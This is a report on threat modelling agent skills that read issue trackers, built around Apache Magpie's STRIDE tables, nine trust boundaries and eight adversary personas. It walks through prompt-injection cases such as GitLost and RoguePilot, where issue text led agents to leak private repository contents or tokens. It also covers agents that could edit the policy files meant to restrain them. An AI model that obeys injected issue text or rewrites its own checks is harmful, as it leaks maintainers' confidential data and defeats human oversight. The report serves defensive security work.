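# Threat modelling agent skills that read issue trackers: STRIDE, trust boundaries and adversary personas

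## What are agent skills, and why is an issue tracker a risky thing for them to read?

An agent skill is a text file of instructions, often with scripts beside it, that a language-model agent loads to carry out one kind of task. Open-source maintainers use skills for routine project work, such as sorting bug reports, finding duplicates, drafting fixes and preparing releases. For much of this work, the agent first reads something a stranger wrote, and it often goes on to publish something under the maintainer's name.

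Threat modelling means working out in advance who might abuse a system, how they might do it, and what defences they would face. STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, is one of the standard methods. Apache Magpie, an open-source library of skills for maintainers, has had a public STRIDE model since May 2026, and its developers last revised the model in November 2026. Magpie is the main real example used below.

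### The agent, the harness and the skill file

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when another program, the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a shell command or fetching an issue. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the task is done or the operator stops it. The operator is the maintainer who runs the agent and approves its actions. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Goose are all harnesses. Apache Magpie's *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for programs that choose their actions in response to natural-language conversation, which excludes programs that follow a flow chart coded in advance.

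A skill narrows that open-ended loop to one workflow. In Magpie it is a markdown file with a short metadata header, sometimes with scripts or reference documents attached. The glossary in the threat model, Apache Magpie (2026), describes the file as a prompt that the harness loads, and says "it directs the agent, it is not code". Installing a skill mostly means putting the file where a harness will look for it. The Apache Software Foundation's *airflow steward*, the installation notes of Magpie's predecessor, gives a recipe that copies the setup skill into one shared directory and links to it from the skills folder of each agent the project uses. Harnesses commonly show the model only each skill's name and description at first, and load the full text when a request matches. The skill's instructions then sit in the same context as the request, the tool results and whatever else the agent has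 read.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on skills, give a formal definition that helps to locate the danger. A skill is a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, T is the condition under which it has finished, and R is the interface through which an agent or another skill calls it. The policy π does the work:

π : O × H → A ∪ Σ

O is the set of possible observations, H the history of earlier observations and actions, A the set of available actions, and Σ the library of other skills. At each step, the policy π takes the current observation and the history, and returns either an action or a call to another skill. If the observation is a bug report, the reporter has written part of the input to π. The report also stays in H, so a sentence the agent read at step three can still affect what it does at step thirty. Because the output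 may come from Σ, a misled skill can in principle call another. Jiang and colleagues use the definition to distinguish skills from tools, which are single operations with a fixed interface. The points about reporters here apply that definition to issue trackers.

Skills can still be worth using. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a February 2026 benchmark in which human-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated lowered the rate by 1.3 points.

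A skill family is a group of skills that serve one workflow and share data stores, credentials or outputs. Apache Magpie ships its skills in families, and its introductory guide invites projects to adopt only the ones they need: one for security reports, one for the pull-request queue (code changes waiting for review) and one for a backlog of ordinary issues. For a threat model, the sharing matters more than the packaging, because the next skill reads the summary that one skill posts on an issue, and all of them may be able to use a token that an operator grants for one skill.

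### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The name echoes SQL injection, an older problem with databases. Programmers used to paste a visitor's input straight into a database command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of command language could change what the database did. SQL injection is easier to fix than prompt injection because programmers can send the command and the visitor's values separately, so that the database never interprets the values as commands.

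A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the operator's request, the skill file and the fetched issue as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and runs the same computation over all of them. Harnesses label which stretch came from whom, and developers train models to give the labelled stretches different weight. This helps, but the labels are themselves tokens, and training makes a model less likely to follow the wrong stretch without guaranteeing that it never will. A rule such as "treat external content as data", which Apache Magpie's mission statement calls a hard rule, has the same weakness when it exists only as text in a skill file, because it reaches the model through the same channel as the external content.

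Magpie's maintainers assume this in their design. "No prompt-engineering technique neutralises this surface," they write in the Apache Magpie principles, referring to all the attacker-written text that agents read. As a fallback, they have the operating system block the agent's subprocess from opening credentials files or contacting unknown hosts.

An issue tracker is a particularly awkward source of such text. On a public tracker, almost anyone can open an account and post whenever they choose, and on many platforms the author can edit a report after a maintainer has looked at it. Good bug reports are also full of instructions to install a certain version, run a command or open a file. A filter that removed every imperative sentence would remove the steps to reproduce the bug, which the agent needs in order to help. "Run the tests with this flag" can be evidence about the bug or an order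 to the agent, depending on who wrote it and why, and a model has to infer that from context.

A private tracker is less safe than it looks. In its threat model's table of inputs, Apache Magpie classes issue titles, bodies, comments, code changes and attachments as untrusted "even on a private tracker". Restricting who can read an entry doesn't make its text trustworthy, since the text may well have begun as an email from an unknown reporter. Magpie treats everything the agent reads as external, including an archive page it has just fetched, unless the material entered the project's own repository through a reviewed pull request (a proposed code change that somebody approved).

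Two different problems have similar names. In the first, the skill file itself is hostile, so an operator who installs it installs the attacker's instructions. Jiang and colleagues report nearly 1,200 such skills in a single marketplace campaign. Reviewing skill files and pinning their versions are natural defences. In the second, an honest maintainer wrote a sound skill file, but while following it the agent reads a stranger's text that diverts it from its task. Inspecting the skill file will not reveal this attack, because the attack is in the stranger's text, which may not have been written yet. The threat modelling in the rest of this report concerns the second problem.

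### What a threat model is for

A threat model describes in writing what a system protects, from whom, how, and with what gaps. It is useful mainly for making decisions. Magpie's developers wrote theirs for security teams deciding whether to enable a skill, contributors proposing a new one, and the bodies that review the project before a release. The current version also helps people who receive vulnerability reports about Magpie itself. It states which properties the project claims and which it disclaims, so they can tell a failure to provide a claimed property from a limitation the project had already declared.

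There is some evidence that threat modelling saves work elsewhere. The Apache Software Foundation, in *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, reports that scans of its projects' code cost about 20 per cent less when the scanner had a reviewed threat model, because it no longer had to work out design decisions that the projects had already written down. The foundation's figure covers only its own programme, and it measures the cost of looking for flaws, not whether systems with threat models suffer fewer attacks.

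STRIDE structures the search for threats by sorting them into six categories, whose initials form its name. Each category corresponds to a property that a secure system should have. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999, in an internal paper called *The Threats to Our Products*.

| Category | What fails | An ordinary software example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in to a colleague's account with a stolen password. |
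| Tampering | Integrity | A shopper edits the price in a web form before submitting it, and the shop charges the edited price. |
| Repudiation | Accountability | A client denies placing an order, and the broker's records cannot show who placed it. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer changes one digit in a web address and sees another customer's invoice. |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests leaves a ticket site unable to serve real buyers. |
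| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A bug lets an ordinary user run commands as the administrator. |

The person making the threat model goes through the parts of a system, or the places where data crosses between them, and asks whether any of the six STRIDE threats could happen at each one. The categories overlap, and practitioners argue about borderline cases, but the list is meant to help people remember threats, and a threat in a debatable category still gets recorded.

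Prompt injection is a technique and has no STRIDE category of its own. Its category depends on what the attacker gains. In Magpie's threat model, an injected message counts as tampering if it would change how an agent classifies a report, information disclosure if it would draw confidential text into a reply, and elevation of privilege if it would get one skill to behave as a more powerful one.

### Apache Magpie

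Magpie began as tooling for security reports at Apache Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data workflows. Jarek Potiuk, an Airflow maintainer who now chairs Magpie, described "Airflow Steward" on a mailing list as the first stage of extracting that tooling, likely to become "Apache Steward". The founding members chose the name Magpie in May 2026. On 30 June the Apache Software Foundation announced it as a top-level project, which means it governs itself. *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Project* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) lists four areas of work: handling security issues from start to finish, triaging issues and pull requests, mentoring contributors, and providing development skills for people writing code.

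The security process is the oldest part and the one the STRIDE model covers. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security workflow* divides the process into 16 steps and assigns each to a human role.

A triager handles steps 1 to 5. A report arrives on a private mailing list, and a skill classifies it, proposes an entry in the private tracker and drafts an acknowledgement. The team then debates whether the problem deserves a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. If the debate stalls for about 30 days, the triager asks a wider group. The team decides by consensus whether the report is valid.

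In steps 6 to 11, a developer handles the CVE number, writes the fix with or without a skill's help, and gets it merged. The fix usually goes through a public pull request while the vulnerability is still under embargo, which means the report stays confidential until the public advisory. The pull request therefore must not contain any hint that it concerns security.

In steps 12 to 16, a release manager ships the fix and sends the advisory. Once the advisory appears in the public archive, a skill publishes the CVE record and closes the tracker entry in a single pass. The manager then checks the result and handles any credit corrections.

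It is not entirely clear who uses Apache Magpie. The project's front page lists one user, Airflow, and dates its adoption to April 2026, before the project had its current name. The project also claims there that its skills have handled "thousands of issues", but the chart of maintainer time saved is labelled "illustrative", so it is not a measurement. The mission statement names other projects as hoped-for pilots. The Apache Software Foundation lists a Magpie-based workflow on its security wiki among the approaches that work well for its projects, but does not say how many have adopted it.

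Projects switch Magpie on by mode, a mode being roughly a level of permitted automation. Apache Magpie's *Modes* gave this picture in November 2026:

| Mode | What the agent does | Status | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Classifies, routes and finds duplicates; every output is a suggestion | Stable for security, experimental elsewhere | 40 |
| Mentoring | Explains issues and project conventions to newcomers | Experimental | 7 |
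| Drafting | Writes a fix and opens a pull request for human review | Stable for security, experimental elsewhere | 13 |
| Pairing | Reviews a developer's own changes before submission | Experimental | 3 |
| Autonomous | Would merge trivial changes without a human | Off | 0 |

Another 22 skills handle installation and upkeep. Triage mode and Drafting mode matter most for what follows. In both, the operator must confirm each specific change that other people can observe, from a label to an email, before the skill makes it. The principles document gives the example of a skill that triages 200 pull requests in ten minutes, or three seconds each. At that pace, an operator on a busy day may read very little before confirming a change.

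The first version of the threat model, dated 7 May 2026, covered only the security family, with five trust boundaries (points where data or control passes between parties that are trusted to different degrees) and five types of adversary. On 8 September the developers added three skills that turn private decision history into public security documents. On 27 October they produced an unratified draft that widened the model to the whole of Magpie and reorganised it around a template from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security initiative. The 5 November revision added a maintainer's answers to eleven open questions, each checked against the code, and raised the number of properties the project claims to provide from 31 to 36.

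The STRIDE tables are in the May model, which is kept almost unchanged as an appendix. They cover only the security family of skills. The appendix says this family has fifteen skills, but its groups list only fourteen. The missing one seems to be a drafting skill that enrols a project with an automated security scanner.

### Three invented skills

Magpie is too big to keep in mind all at once, and its STRIDE tables leave out the skills that handle ordinary public bug reports. A smaller, invented family of skills avoids both problems. It belongs to an imaginary open-source project with a public tracker, where anyone may file an issue, and a private one, where the security team keeps vulnerability reports under embargo.

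- **Triage-issue** reads a new public issue and posts a summary and labels.
- **Find-duplicates** reads issues and earlier summaries, and proposes closures.
- **Draft-fix** reads an issue, edits code, runs tests and opens a pull request.

On an uneventful day, a user reports that the program crashes when its configuration file is empty. Triage-issue posts a two-sentence summary of the crash and labels the issue as a parser bug. Find-duplicates compares the issue and that summary with older ones, finds a March report of the same crash, and proposes closing the new issue with a link to the old one. Draft-fix reads the issue that stays open, adds a check for empty files, runs the test suite on the operator's machine, and opens a pull request.

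One operator runs all three skills in the same harness and approves what they publish. She is also on the security team, so her login gives access to both the public and private trackers, although none of the skills needs the private one. Magpie has close counterparts in `issue-triage`, `issue-deduplicate` and `issue-fix-workflow`, which are all still experimental.

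## Where do the trust boundaries lie in a family of skills?

To find the trust boundaries in a family of skills, write three lists for each skill:

1. what it reads, and who can write there
2. what it writes, and who can read it
3. which credentials it holds, and what they reach

The next step is to follow the data from the first list to the second and mark a boundary wherever trust changes, for example where a stranger's words enter the agent or where text from a private place comes out in a public one. Each "who" should be the widest group possible, so the entry for a public issue is "anyone with an account", even though most people who file issues are honest users. Likewise, if a login gives access to two trackers, both go on the list, even if the skill file mentions only one.

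Apache Magpie's threat model defines two things to look for. Untrusted ingress is any read of content that an attacker could have written. Privileged egress is any action that publishes or changes something outside the agent's machine.

### The lists for the invented skills

| Skill | What it reads, and who can write there | What it writes, and who can read it | What its credentials reach |
|---|---|---|---|
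| Triage-issue | New public issues: anyone with an account | Summaries and labels on the public tracker: everyone | Both trackers, though it needs only the public one |
| Find-duplicates | Public issues: anyone with an account. Earlier summaries: triage-issue, working from strangers' text | Proposed closures: the operator. Approved closures: everyone | Both trackers, though it needs only the public one |
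| Draft-fix | A public issue: anyone with an account. Code and tests: contributors whose changes passed review | Edited files and test results on the operator's machine: the operator. Pull requests: everyone | Both trackers, the code repository, and any file on the machine that the harness lets it open |

All three skills read text written by strangers, so each has a trust boundary at its input. Each has another at its output, where the operator approves its work before it becomes public. Draft-fix has a third between the agent and the operator's machine, because it runs tests on code it has just edited, and a stranger's report influenced those edits.

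The private tracker appears only in the last column. A diagram based on the skills' instructions would leave it out, along with the boundary between the embargoed reports and the public tracker. But an agent that follows injected text can try anything the login allows, even if the skill file doesn't mention it.

The summaries in the find-duplicates row carry the operator's name because her login posted them, but a stranger supplied the facts and perhaps some of the wording. The list should record who originally supplied that content. A later section covers what a stranger can pass along through these summaries.

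Each row gives an idea of how much damage a failure could do. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". All three invented skills have this combination, two of them mainly because of the login. If the operator gave triage-issue and find-duplicates a token for the public tracker alone, and the harness kept them away from her files, they would have nothing confidential to leak. Draft-fix is harder to restrict because it has to work on her machine. Microsoft (2026) more broadly advises defenders to treat an AI workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has secrets, tools for reading files or a channel to the outside.

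Magpie's developers keep the same lists on a larger scale. They sort everything the skills read into 12 classes of input, and record who controls each class, how far to trust it and which components read it. Their table of outputs has an extra column, which seems worth copying, for what the next reader must not assume. For example, the next reader must not assume that Magpie's tools have cleaned the text they fetch for the model.

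### Magpie's nine boundaries

The developers' trust boundaries B1 to B5 come from the May model of the security skills, and B6 to B9 come from the October draft.

| Boundary | What crosses | What constrains the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| B1: outside text and skill | Emails, tracker entries, pull-request text, report files, fetched web pages | The rule that outside text is data; a tool that redacts personal details |
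| B2: skill and private tracker | Confidential reports and team discussion on the way in; labels and comments on the way out | The scope of the agent's GitHub token for reads; approval prompts for writes |
| B3: private tracker and public repository | The fix and the pull request that contains it | Only the `security-issue-fix` skill may write across during an embargo, without tracker contents or security wording |
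| B4: before and after the advisory | CVE numbers, security wording, credit to the reporter | Skills wait until the tracker holds the address of the public advisory |
| B5: the agent's machine and outside services | Requests going out, responses coming in | A list of permitted hosts, which the sandbox enforces |
| B6: agent and enforcement layer | Proposed commands, and files the agent has written | Code outside the sandbox that decides whether a command may run |
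| B7: distribution and operator's machine | Skills and tools, at installation or upgrade | Pinned versions and checksums, for some ways of installing |
| B8: configuration and agent | Shared project settings and the operator's personal ones | Review of shared settings; a rule that settings may add to the safety baseline but never weaken it |
| B9: Magpie and other model providers | Code changes and decisions for a second model to check; its answers | A register of approved models for private content; the answers count as untrusted |

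Some of the constraints are weaker than they look in a table. The permitted hosts at B5 include GitHub, where an attacker can also have a repository. At B7, people who install from the plugin marketplace get whatever is on Magpie's main branch, with no signature to check, and the project doesn't currently require a second person to approve changes to that branch. At B9, Magpie limits the prompt it sends to another company's model for review, but not which of the project's files that model then opens. A later section covers which controls still work once the model has followed injected text.

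### Four that are easy to miss

The private tracker needs two boundaries because it is confidential but untrusted. B1 protects the agent from the tracker's entries, and B2 protects the team's confidential material from people who shouldn't see or change it. A merged source file in a public project is the reverse case, since anyone can read it but only reviewed changes get in.

GitHub uses a different default in Agentic Workflows, its service for running coding agents on events in a repository. The service's integrity filter hides content from the agent according to the author's standing with the project. In public repositories, the filter normally admits only text by owners, members and collaborators. In private ones, according to GitHub's documentation, the default is no filtering. That default suits repositories where only colleagues write, but it suits a security tracker badly. Turning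 the filter on might not help much, because it checks the account that posted the text, and a skill that imports emails posts them from an account the project trusts.

**The embargo, at B4,** separates the time before an advisory is published from the time after, whereas most boundaries separate places. If the advisory goes out on Thursday, a pull request that describes a crash as a security hole is a leak on Monday but ordinary documentation on Friday, even though the diagram is the same on both days.

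Somebody therefore has to define what a skill must observe before it treats the embargo as over. In Magpie's process, the advisory goes out at step 13, but the skills wait until step 14, when the tracker records the published advisory's address. Waiting adds a short delay, but it means a skill doesn't have to infer from the team's conversation that the advisory is probably out. The private tracker is itself untrusted, though, so an address entered there proves little until somebody confirms that the advisory exists. Magpie requires that confirmation before the CVE record is published.

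The embargo also affects when identifiers are safe to share. Magpie's developers treat the address of a private tracker entry as harmless, because an outsider who follows it can't see the contents. But if the address appeared beside a public code change, an observer would know that the change concerns a private security report. The skills therefore add the link only after the advisory is published.

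**B6 separates the agent from the code that checks it.** Magpie's developers treat the model, the harness and the checking programs as separate because they class the model as a "semi-trusted executor", one that follows its instructions but that outside text can steer. They keep this separation even though the harness and the checking programs both run on the operator's laptop, and the model acts through the harness even when it runs on a provider's servers. The model proposes a command, and programs outside the sandbox decide whether it may run and what it may touch. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* makes a similar distinction, defining the agent as a process in an untrusted context with read-only permissions.

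Besides commands, anything the agent can write, including a file in the project folder, crosses B6 as untrusted input if a checking program later reads it. Magpie had a defect of this kind. Its vetted-ops tool carries out only a fixed catalogue of operations, within limits set by a policy file, and the agent could edit that file. The developers fixed this, and the tool now writes to GitHub only under a policy that matches, byte for byte, a copy the user has placed where the agent can't write.

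In the invented family, the lesson applies to draft-fix, which edits the project repository. Suppose the operator writes a small script that blocks dangerous test commands and keeps its settings in that repository. The agent could then change the rules meant to restrain it, so the settings have to be stored somewhere else.

**Configuration, at B8.** The table for the invented skills omits the settings a skill reads. A project might keep a settings file for triage-issue that lists the existing labels and specifies how long a summary should be and when to mention a maintainer by name. Anyone who can change this file can steer every later run, with more authority than any reporter has. Settings belong in the first list, and the question "who can write there?" applies to them as much as to an issue.

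Magpie accepts shared settings only through reviewed pull requests, and lets each operator add personal ones. Neither kind may weaken the rules on safety, confidentiality, privacy or outside text. But the model applies this restriction as it interprets the settings, and no program enforces it. If a bad setting gets through review, the remaining defence is the model's judgement about whether the setting or the rule takes precedence.

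An operator may also open someone else's repository, which can contain files with the same names and locations as genuine settings files. Magpie treats these files as untrusted until the operator adopts the project, because opening a repository must not be enough to install an attacker's code.

### Why five became nine

The boundaries in the May model follow a vulnerability report through the security skills. The report arrives from outside (B1), goes into the private tracker (B2), leads to a public fix (B3) and becomes public when the advisory appears (B4). B5 covers the services that the machine contacts along the way. The wider October draft also had to cover the installers, the checking programs and the tools that consult other models. B6 to B9 apply to every family of skills, including those that never handle an embargoed report.

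Much of what lies on the far side of the new boundaries was already there in May. The May model includes the sandbox settings and approval prompts, for example, but mainly as defences. The October draft treats the defences as parts of the system with their own inputs, which an attacker might reach. This seems to be the more important change, and a project could make it without adding any skills.

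A threat model can have fewer than nine boundaries. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* has four: human to agent, agent to agent, agent to tool, and agent to the platform's control systems, such as package registries and release pipelines. It places configuration under human to agent, along with prompts and approvals. These categories suit a toolkit that other people will build into systems Microsoft has never seen. But they leave no obvious place for an embargo, and a public issue and a private vulnerability report would probably both arrive through "agent to tool". A maintainer could start with Microsoft's four boundaries and split any that groups people she trusts differently.

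### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 Noma Labs, the research group of Noma Security, published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. It read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened a public issue that resembled a routine request from a sales executive. After an automated rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The repositories appear to have been Noma's own test projects, so the demonstration exposed no real secrets.

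The three lists for this workflow would have been short: it read issues that anyone could write, wrote comments that anyone could read, and held a credential for every repository in the organisation. GitHub had guardrails against this sort of request at the equivalent of B1, but the researchers got past them after trying variations. The workflow lacked B3, a boundary between private repositories and public comments. If the credential had covered only the public repository, the agent would have found nothing private to post, even if it had obeyed the stranger completely.

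In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi similarly describes the problem as a mismatch between where the agent has permissions and where its inputs come from. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had exploited the same mistake in the May 2025 attack that Willison wrote about. They also used a malicious public issue to extract private information from an agent connected to GitHub through GitHub's own server for AI tools.

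Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* gives some support to the second view. By default, an agent can read only its own repository and public ones, and someone has to supply an extra credential before it can read other private repositories. So an organisation wasn't exposed merely because it used the service, as Noma's summary could suggest. But an operator could easily give the agent too much access by leaving out `allowed-repos`, the setting that limits which repositories it may read. Without that setting, the agent can read everything the credential reaches, so a token added to let it consult one private library might also let it read fifty others.

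In early July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* states that GitHub later updated its documentation, and that Noma believes the design flaw remains. Kiteworks, which sells access controls for AI agents, gives no details of the update. GitHub's page on cross-repository operations explains how to restrict an agent's reads but does not warn against combining a stranger's issues with access to private repositories.

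GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October, for every repository on its site (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with narrower permissions do the writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't extend to workflows whose authors grant direct write access or add custom jobs. Nor would they have supplied the missing boundary in GitLost, because that agent needed only to read files and post a comment, and its operator had allowed both.

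### RoguePilot

In GitLost, an automated rule started the agent. RoguePilot, a flaw that Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, needed someone the project trusted to open a codespace, a development environment that GitHub hosts in the cloud, from a malicious issue. The Hacker News reports that GitHub's assistant Copilot then automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. The description could make Copilot leak the repository's access token, which would give an attacker control of the repository. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched the flaw after Orca reported it.

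The developer clicked a button that GitHub provides for the purpose, so she wasn't careless. Her click sent a stranger's text across B1 and into the place where her own request would normally go. Someone listing Copilot's inputs might easily have recorded this text as "the developer's prompt" and marked it as trusted.

The first list should therefore include whatever the harness or platform loads automatically when a session starts, such as an issue description, a branch name or the output of an earlier run. In the invented family, the operator might start draft-fix from a button beside an issue. She and her decision to start work are trusted, but the text of the issue still comes from a stranger.

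### Can anyone draw boundaries around something that decides as it goes?

A trust boundary diagram depends on knowing where data will go. In ordinary software, the code determines most of this in advance, but an agent determines it during the run. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges that agents are non-deterministic, consume untrusted inputs and make decisions at run time. The same skill may open one file today and five tomorrow. GitHub even offers a wildcard setting that lets the agent choose at run time which repository to write to. One objection to diagramming is therefore that, if the agent keeps moving the boundaries, a diagram is out of date before anyone has reviewed it.

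But a threat model has to cover what an agent could do, not predict what it will do, and people fix most of that before the run starts. A GitHub workflow file, for example, has a header that declares its triggers, permissions, network access and permitted outputs. GitHub's FAQ explains that a compiler copies the header into a separate file, which is the one that runs. Authors can edit the instructions below the header at any time, but a change to the header has no effect until they compile again. The agent's behaviour can therefore vary between runs while its permissions stay the same. Even with the wildcard, which lets the agent name any repository, it can write only to those its token covers.

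Most of the reads and writes on a list of this kind will never occur, and with a broad credential an entry may be as vague as "every repository in the organisation". Such an entry is useless for predicting what a run will do, but it is a good reason to replace the credential. In GitLost, that one entry would have exposed the problem.

The reply assumes that the agent cannot extend its own permissions, but sometimes it can. Kiteworks cites a 2025 vulnerability in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, that let the agent's output redefine the limits of its sandbox. The editable policy file in Magpie was a similar flaw. With such a flaw, the boundary moves at run time and the list is wrong. This is much of the reason for drawing B6 and for keeping everything that defines the agent's permissions on the far side of it.

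Operators also move trust boundaries when they change settings. Apache Magpie's developers describe a maintainer who gives the agent access to the credentials folder while debugging a login problem, then forgets to revoke it. Their automated check covers the settings that Magpie ships, so it misses local edits like this one. Nothing detects during a run that the operator has turned off the approval prompts, either. The lists should therefore come from the settings on the machine that will run the skills, and somebody should recheck them when those settings change.

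The objection is strongest for data whose trustworthiness changes as it moves. Once triage-issue has summarised a stranger's report, nothing in the summary shows that it came from a stranger, and a table written in advance can't track that change. Magpie's tools don't mark the origin of the text they pass to the model. GitHub's integrity filter partly addresses this problem. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter is based on decentralised information flow control, a formal method for tracking how trustworthy and how secret each piece of data is as it moves through a system. Tracking data at run time could enforce a trust boundary, which a table can only record.

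Somebody still has to decide which authors to trust, but triage exists to deal with people the project doesn't know. GitHub Next suggests a middle setting for triage that leaves out first-time accounts, but people with new accounts also find real bugs. GitHub instructs users to switch the filter off for triage workflows that need to see everyone's issues.

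## Who are the adversaries, and what can each of them do?

A list of trust boundaries shows where an attack could cross, and adversary personas describe who could attempt it and why. Each persona is a named type of attacker with stated capabilities, a goal and points of attack. Magpie's developers attach at least one persona to every entry in their STRIDE tables.

### What a persona has to state

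If the operator of the invented family writes down "a hacker could use prompt injection against triage-issue", nobody can test that claim. The hacker might have an ordinary account or the operator's own password, and he might want a secret, a wrong label or a crashed laptop.

A more useful version would be: "A stranger with a new account on the public tracker can open and edit issues, but can't apply labels, approve anything or read the private tracker. He wants the text of an embargoed report, and attacks through the body of an issue that triage-issue will read." The operator can test this by putting a fake report containing a distinctive phrase in a private test tracker, filing issues from a fresh account, and checking whether the phrase turns up in a proposed summary. Finding the phrase there confirms that the threat is real, but not finding it shows only that those particular issues failed.

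What an adversary can't do matters as much as what they can. If an attack works only after the tester applies a label, the threat belongs to somebody with more access than a stranger. A persona's limits can also be wrong. Magpie's malicious reporter can't see the agent's internal state, which is plausible for someone who emails a private list and waits for an answer. But someone who files a public issue can read the summary that triage-issue posts, reword the text and file another. The GitLost researchers got past GitHub's guardrails by trying variations.

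Some threat models don't use personas. OpenClaw's *Threat Model*, a draft for an agent that people reach through chat channels, sorts 37 threats by the attacker's tactic, such as reconnaissance or persistence. This is a good way to avoid overlooking a technique. But its entry for token theft, which it rates as high risk, does not specify who might steal the token, and protecting it from a malicious skill requires different defences than protecting it on a stolen laptop.

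### Magpie's eight personas

P1 to P5 come from Apache Magpie's May model, and P6 to P8 from the October draft.

| Persona | What it can do | What it can't do | Goal | Where it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: malicious reporter | Write any email, headers and attachments | Read the tracker or see the agent's internal state | Leak tracker contents, prompts or credentials; get a genuine report closed; make the agent fetch and run hostile content | Skills that import reports or look for duplicates |
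| P2: hostile public contributor | Read everything public; comment on pull requests | Read the tracker | Confirm or work out an embargoed vulnerability, or publish it first | The public fix and its cross-references |
| P3: compromised dependency | Run any code with the privileges of the agent's host process | No limit given | Steal tracker contents and credentials; reach commit signing | Every skill |
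| P4: network attacker | Block connections | Intercept encrypted traffic or redirect host names, by assumption | Feed the agent a false archive page or CVE record | Skills that fetch pages or contact the CVE system |
| P5: negligent insider | Read the whole tracker, relax the sandbox, override the redaction tool | No limit given | None | Every skill |
| P6: steered agent | Propose any command; write any file the sandbox allows | Act outside the sandbox without the enforcement layer or the operator's approval | Whatever the text it read asks for | Commands and files that cross B6 |
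| P7: hostile repository | Contain any file, even where Magpie expects configuration | Change the operator's personal settings or installed plugins | None given | Setup and startup checks, when the operator opens it |
| P8: compromised distribution source | Deliver altered skills or tools | No limit given | None given | Installation and upgrade |

P2 is easy to underrate because it can attack without sending the agent anything. It can read what the skills publish, and filtering incoming text won't prevent that.

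As written, P4 can't achieve its goal. It wants to supply false data, but the threat model assumes that interception fails, so P4 can only block connections. The persona is still useful for finding mistakes in Magpie's own code. The developers give the example of a tool that follows a redirect to another host and sends its access token along. A tester with P4 in mind would look for this kind of bug, and the project has had one before.

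P8 is closer to an event than a persona. Magpie defines it as a change to its main branch that no second person reviewed, or a compromised third-party source of skills, so a tester would have to invent the attacker's goal. The Hacker News (2026) describes a comparable case in which attackers took over actions-cool/issues-helper, a popular component for automated jobs on GitHub. They moved every existing version tag to a malicious commit that harvested credentials from the pipelines that ran it. An attacker like this wants the secrets of everyone downstream, and P8 could sensibly include that goal.

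A persona describes an attacker's position relative to one system, so one attack can also involve several personas, depending on whose threat model it appears in. In the April attack on elementary-data, a Python package, an outsider used script injection to trigger the project's release pipeline. Trend Micro found that the pipeline then published a malicious package with a legitimate signature. The attacker was an outsider with a way into elementary-data's automation, but for anyone whose agent tools loaded the package, the same attack would have fallen under P3.

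### The insider who means no harm

The threat model includes the negligent insider (P5) because an accidental leak does the same damage as a deliberate one. P5 is a member of the security team who pastes confidential text into a public place or gives the agent more access than the threat model accounts for. One example is the maintainer who left the credentials folder open after debugging.

Because this persona has no hostile goal, her description needs to say what she was trying to do and what made the mistake easy. A tester can reproduce a situation like "an operator debugging a failed login at the end of the day". Identity checks don't help, because she is who she claims to be. Magpie instead relies on its redaction tool and on approval prompts, which force her to look again before she publishes.

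Magpie treats carelessness inconsistently. The May model covers a careless paste but partly rules out careless approval, because it assumes that whoever reviews an agent's fix is competent and acts in good faith. If the reviewer approves fixes without reading them, that assumption fails, and the arrangement becomes the Autonomous mode that the model excludes. Careless approval seems the more likely mistake for someone who approves dozens of changes in a sitting, and a model of any skill family that relies on approval should include it.

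### Is the steered agent really an adversary?

P6 is the system's own model after it has read outside text and begun to follow instructions in it. Magpie's developers use this persona to ask what would happen if every command the model proposed were the worst one available. Doing so doesn't require believing that the model has turned hostile.

The main argument for treating the agent as an adversary is that its powers differ from those of whoever steered it. A malicious reporter can write an email, but the agent that reads it can propose shell commands and edit files, and it acts through the operator's login. A threat model that covers only the reporter might describe the email in detail and omit what the login gives access to. Different outsiders can also steer the agent to the same end, through an issue, a web page or a repository file, and the defences against what the agent does next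 shouldn't depend on which outsider steered it.

P6 also makes testing easier. The operator can replace the model with a short script that requests a forbidden file and check whether the harness refuses, so she doesn't need a prompt injection that works on the current model. The result will still hold after a new model release as long as the harness and its settings stay the same.

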